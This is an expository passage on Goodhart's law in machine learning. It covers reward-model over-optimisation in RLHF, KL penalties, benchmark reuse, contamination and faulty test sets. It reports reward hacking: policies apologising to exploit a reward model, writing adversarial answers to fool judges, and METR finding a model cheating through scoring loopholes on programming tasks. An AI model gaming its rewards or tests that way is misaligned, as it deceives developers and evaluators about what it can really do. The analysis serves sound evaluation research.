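In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from it. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. In most of the others it did not fall, even though the proxy was imperfect. The percentage depends on the choice of worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for practical systems.

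They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and any reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Optimising a proxy therefore means moving through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until the path meets a face and has to turn.

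A hypothetical cleaning robot divides its time between floors, windows and standing idle. Its proxy reward is 2 points for time spent on floors and 1 for windows. The owner might value windows twice as much as floors, or floors at 3 and windows at 2.

| Floors, windows, idle | Proxy reward | True reward, windows worth more | True reward, floors worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
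| 60%, 40%, 0% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

At first, the robot can raise the proxy fastest by spending its idle time on floors, which helps either owner. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from windows, which harms the first owner and helps the second.

Whether the true reward falls along a face depends on the true reward's angle from the proxy and the proxy's angle from the perpendicular to that face. Both are measured among changes that keep the total time at 100%. The true reward can fall only if the first angle is larger than the second. At the face where idle time reaches zero, the proxy is 30° from the perpendicular. The first owner's true reward is 60° from the proxy and the second's is only 11°, so the second owner's true reward cannot fall along this face. Later faces tend to be less favourable, because the proxy's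 angle from the perpendicular keeps shrinking along the path of steepest ascent.

This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy. Optimisation should stop when the proxy's increase per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. In the example, the rate on the second stretch is half the maximum. A developer who allowed for an angle of 60° would require at least 0.87 of the maximum rate, and so would stop when idle time ran out. Among the policies along the path, this one has the best worst-case result over all true rewards within the angle. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

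The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The example shows why, since stopping would give up 0.4 of a possible 3.0 if floors were worth more to the owner. The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle. If the angle to the true reward is larger than the developer assumed, the true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule.

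### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to answers on which they trust the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence. The penalty did allow a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

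The penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some other policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the chance that an answer's reward exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³ for *t* above 1, the average reward is 1.5. Raising the frequency of answers with rewards above 100 from one in a million to 1% doubles the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of answers with rewards above 10,000 to one in 10,000 also doubles the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. If those huge rewards are errors, 99.99% of the second policy's answers are as good as before, and the rest need not be any better.

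With normally distributed rewards this is impossible, because raising the average by 1.5 standard deviations requires at least 1.1 nats of KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain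 less than 0.03 in average reward, so the search did not find a way to raise average reward substantially at a low KL divergence. However, it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that answers with large errors in their favour tend to be bad. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. Either way, using a KL penalty does not explain why RLHF often works.

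### Over-optimisation in later systems

Developers can also fit a policy directly to preference comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so answer length was not the proxy's only flaw.

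Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. A reward model that adds the same constant to every correct score still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-*n* sampling does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true reward only rises, only falls, or falls before it rises.

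Errors in the objective matter only if a policy can exploit them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

Developers who write the reward themselves can make similar mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citations that looked well supported, the right format and a correct answer. Its reward held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer answers did not help, because the model could still collect most of the points without answering correctly. This is one practitioner's account of one run, but the cause was the reward formula rather than a shortage of data.

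A low reported KL divergence doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold up either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions, at a logged divergence of about 0.007 nats. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The logged figure is probably an average per token, because a divergence of 0.007 nats over whole answers could change the probability of a correct answer by at most about 6 percentage points on average.

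A single gold score can hide a problem that is getting worse. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots in simulation on rewards from a model that judges images. Overall task success went up while one specific kind of failure became more common, so a plot of the success rate alone would not have shown any over-optimisation.

Policies may also exploit the gold judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. Policies trained on judges that reason before scoring received high scores from the gold judge, unlike those trained on judges that do not. But they did so partly by learning to write adversarial answers, which also scored highly on a popular public benchmark. A rising gold score in such an experiment is therefore not enough to show that the answers have improved, and someone still has to read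 them to check.

### Where the likeness to ordinary training ends

Fresh examples, penalties and early stopping can help in RLHF as they do in ordinary training. The main difference is in the data developers use to check the proxy. However much an image classifier changes during training, its held-out images still come from the source that defines its test loss. In RLHF, the policy writes its own answers, and as its score improves, those answers become less like the ones on which developers fitted the reward model. Suppose people prefer longer answers when all the answers they compare have between 50 and 200 words. A reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Held-out comparisons from the same range would not reveal the error, no matter how many were added. A policy that learned to write 1,000 words would then get a high score for answers that people dislike.

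This is extremal Goodhart, and it is more like the bus operator's search for the route with the lowest predicted lateness than like fitting the slope. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons used to fit it, yet optimisation can concentrate on the answers whose scores are far too high.

Validation loss can therefore be a poor guide for choosing a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it predicts robustness. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, an advantage that shrank and often reversed once researchers optimised policies against the reward models.

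The remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers that the policy now writes, retrain the reward model, and continue. If this happens in *k* equal rounds and the constants in the curve stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain in gold score of

$$\beta d\ln k.$$

They did not expect this to hold for very large *k*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Over-optimisation became less severe from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The most robust method restarted each round from the original policy, but this left less room for optimisation.

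## What rebuilt test sets and public competitions show

For years, researchers have compared image classifiers on the same few public test sets and built on the classifiers that scored best. So the test-set score is itself a proxy that a whole field optimises.

### How scores can give away a test set

On a large test set, the optimizer's curse inflates the winner's score only slightly. Theorists worry more about adaptive reuse, in which people use earlier scores to design later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits adaptive reuse. In a competition with yes-or-no questions, a contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question.

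On a test with *n* questions, each kept submission beats 50% by only about 0.4/√*n* on average. But about half of the *k* submissions are kept, and the vote combines their small advantages. The vote's score is roughly Φ(0.56√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table uses 4,000 questions.

| Random submissions | Average score of the best one | Score of the vote | Accuracy on other questions |
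|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes. None of the attributes is related to the labels. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and an absolute value of at least 0.01 in each. About 500 attributes pass this check by chance.

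The analyst then predicted the label by adding up the surviving attributes, each with the sign of its correlation. On the held-out data, each attribute has an average correlation of about 0.015 in the expected direction. Adding 500 of them shifts the total by 7.6 towards the correct label, against a random spread of 22.4, so the prediction is right 63% of the time. The simulation also gave just over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used the same data to confirm the attributes.

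### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. It stops answering all queries after it has given a fixed number of these noisy answers.

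The program also adds noise to the threshold, so its answers hardly depend on any single held-out example. This stability persists through a long series of questions, each based on the answers to earlier ones. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them involve overfitting. In the simulation, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout prevented nearly all of the overfitting to the held-out set. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did carry information. However, the simulation used looser settings than the proof requires.

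Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. A contestant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by some margin η. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, they can improve by η at most 1/η times, so the whole history of *k* submissions reveals at most about

$$\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. That limits how many different submissions the feedback could have led to, and the earlier bound for a choice among *N* models then applies. With the best margin, the error grows in proportion to (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the vote attack produces an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*).

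The guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, it allows an error of about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. But when Blum and Hardt attacked a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, it showed only a small bias. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle, and it ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had.

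A determined contestant can still get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the best scores the Ladder releases, and proposes releasing an estimate from resampled data instead.

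### New images for old classifiers

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) to measure how much harm years of reusing the original test sets had done (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the new sets.

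| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

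Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. Later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test images, and if that had produced their gains, the gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

These slopes make the case look stronger than it is, because accuracies near 100% have little room to fall. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after converting accuracies to positions on a normal curve, where 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On that scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table drop by almost the same amount, 0.45 to 0.47, so the new images were about equally hard on all of them. On ImageNet, the drop rises slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best model. Slight adaptation to the old test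 set could explain this rise, as could a wider range of difficulty among the new images. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing the test set could have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which their design would not detect.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes most of the fall in accuracy on rebuilt test sets to small differences in how people chose the images. For ImageNet, the researchers asked paid workers which images matched a label, then built three test sets of correctly labelled images from the same source, with different approval rates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose approval rates most closely matched those of the old images, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images that workers approved most often.

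*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to a selection effect. About ten workers judged each new image, so its measured approval rate was noisy. Images that reached the required rate often did so by chance, and their true rates were lower. This was a case of the optimizer's curse, though here it made the models look worse. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

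### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions avoid most of this difficulty because the host splits one test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, but the winner is decided by scores on the private part, which stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

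In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within 2 points of each other, and the public average was higher about as often as the private one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a design flaw. One did not split its data at random, one drew its whole test set from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 examples. The results suggest that a test set should have at least 10,000 examples.

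Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, where accuracy was around 55%, public scores were about 1 point higher than private ones. Gaps of this size occurred more often than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions. However, the statistical test treated each submission as independent, while many contestants used the same software and made similar errors. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, reports that public and private scores tend to rise and fall together, with considerable variation.

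Individual teams have overfitted badly. In a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. A plot of the team's results has a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

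A fall in rank alone is weaker evidence. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the leader on a search-engine benchmark's public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the metric. But there were only 45 private queries, against 5,793 public ones, and a leader can only stay in place or fall. If several systems were equally good, we would expect the leader to drop even if nobody had tuned anything to the public queries.

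Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting to the public scores. The site limits how often contestants can submit, and they know that hidden data will decide the prize. Researchers who report results on a public benchmark often face no final test on hidden data.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without intending to. If they check only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best, they extract little information from the test set.

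Recht and colleagues add that researchers choose from a narrow range of models. Nearly all the candidates for ImageNet are networks trained by some form of gradient descent on the same training images, and researchers discard those that fit these images poorly. The number of really different candidates may therefore be small enough for ordinary bounds to hold, even though the number of possible parameter settings is enormous.

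The candidates also make many of the same mistakes, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. Suppose two models each classify 90% of 10,000 images correctly. If their errors were independent, exactly one would be right on 18% of the images, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. If exactly one is right on only 4% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.20 points. Horia Mania and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Recht and colleagues also saw many shared errors on CIFAR-10, but say their experiments give little reason to prefer any one explanation.

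Recht has since criticised the textbook theory of overfitting more broadly. For squared loss, expected test loss is the sum of unavoidable noise, squared bias (the error of the average prediction over all possible training samples) and variance (how much predictions change from sample to sample). Textbooks usually teach that more complex models have lower bias but higher variance. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) accepts the decomposition but denies that it describes a trade-off, because no law forces one term to rise when the other falls.

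Recht is right about the mathematics, since averaging models trained on independent samples lowers variance and leaves bias unchanged. But bias and variance can still trade off in a particular training run. When the bus operator trains on one random pair of trips, squared bias's contribution to expected test loss falls from 5.00 after one step to 0.31 after three and zero in the limit, while variance's contribution rises from 0.63 to 1.91 and then 2.50. Training past step 3 raises expected test loss because variance then grows faster than squared bias shrinks. Recht's argument therefore undermines a general prediction that complex models overfit, but it doesn't cast doubt on the cases in which researchers have measured test loss rising.

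### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Model rankings often stay similar under larger changes in the data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for a set of tissue samples.

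Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test set and accuracy on shifted data can even become negative when the labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model that uses those features to fit the noise may lose little accuracy on the ordinary test set but much more on shifted data.

A strong correlation across many models is also little help in choosing between two models with the same score. Suppose ordinary accuracies range from 20% to 80%, and accuracy on shifted data typically differs by 2 points from the value predicted from the ordinary score. The correlation would be close to 1, but a developer could not use the ordinary score to determine which of two models at 80% will do better in use.

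In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ImageNet classifiers with identical settings except for the random seed, which determined things like their initial weights. The classifiers had nearly the same test accuracy but differed much more on altured images, such as heavily pixelated ones. Networks that diagnosed eye disease from photographs also scored alike on ordinary test images but differed on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data.

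Underspecification means that the training and test data do not determine which of many models that score equally well the developer will get. It can occur without overfitting, since the models' test scores may all be accurate. To find out which model copes with a new camera, a developer would need test images from that camera.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Language models bring a further problem, called contamination. Developers train them on text from the web, which may contain the test questions and answers. A model can then score well by memorising them, even if nobody chose it for its test score.

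In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems that resembled the GSM8K benchmark. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, with drops of up to 8 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the benchmark. Many of the best models of that time showed little or no drop, which makes it less likely that the new problems were simply harder.

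Selection can inflate language models' scores too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had an independent standard error of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis.

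A score can also mislead because the questions are wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to another benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

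Its staff audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests could reject a fix that worked. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score as low as 84%, only about three points above the best result at the time. The share of faulty tests in the rest of the benchmark could be quite different, because the audited problems were not a random sample.

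OpenAI also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. If a faulty test accepts only the original programmer's fix for a bug, a model trained on that fix may pass while a more capable model with a different working fix fails. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In February 2026 it also made major changes to the software it uses to run models on the benchmark, which can shift scores even if the models stay the same.

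### When the system acts on the test

Unlike an image classifier, which can only label the pictures it receives, a model that writes and runs code can sometimes change the conditions of its own test, for instance by exploiting a gap in the scoring program. Optimising for the score can then involve the causal or adversarial variants of Goodhart's law.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to the model's success rates and reports a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a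 loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

By that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. According to R&D World, it was more than 270 hours when METR counted the same attempts as successes. When METR left them out, it was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

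To see how the scoring rule can matter so much, suppose a model succeeds without cheating on 90% of one-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 50% of the time, cheats 30% of the time and fails the other 20%. In the type of curve METR uses, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles.

| How to count cheating | Success rate at 8 hours | Estimated 50% horizon |
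|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71% | 35 hours |
| As success | 80% | 280 hours |

Under the last two rules, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so estimating the horizon requires extending a nearly flat curve far beyond them. A small change in the success rate then changes the estimate a lot. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the confidence interval but would not settle which rule to use, because that depends on what someone wants to know. A developer who wants working software may count the cheating as failure, while someone studying what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may want to measure the cheating separately.

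### Telling the causes apart

A misleading score can have any of four causes, and each requires a different check.

| Cause | How the score misleads | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People report the best of many noisy scores | Score the chosen model on unused items |
| Leaked items | The model learned the answers in training | Write new items and keep them private |
| Faulty items | The scoring rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Have experts inspect items and answers |
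| A system that acts on the test | The model passes without doing the intended task | Inspect what it did during each attempt |

These checks can miss faults, and new items may reproduce the fault in the old ones. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that models often failed, which helps find tests that reject correct fixes but can easily miss tests that accept wrong ones.

Selection, leaks and harder questions all lower the score on new items relative to old ones, so the drop alone does not show which of them caused it. It helps to compare with a model whose training ended before the old items were published, so it cannot have learned from them. Suppose a recent model loses 10 points on the new items and this older model loses 8. Then the new items are probably harder, and leaks may explain much less than the full 10 points.

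The 2-point difference between the two numbers is not an exact measure of the effect of leaks, because the same increase in difficulty can lower models' scores by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the worst lost 12.5. The comparison works best between models that had similar scores on the old items.

The ImageNet and Kaggle results show that scores on reused test sets still ranked models well, which is reassuring, but the results do not show which models researchers would have developed with fresh test data each year. Likewise, evidence that a language model was trained on a benchmark does not show how much this raised its score. To measure that directly, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without the leaked items, which for the largest models would cost about as much as the original training run.
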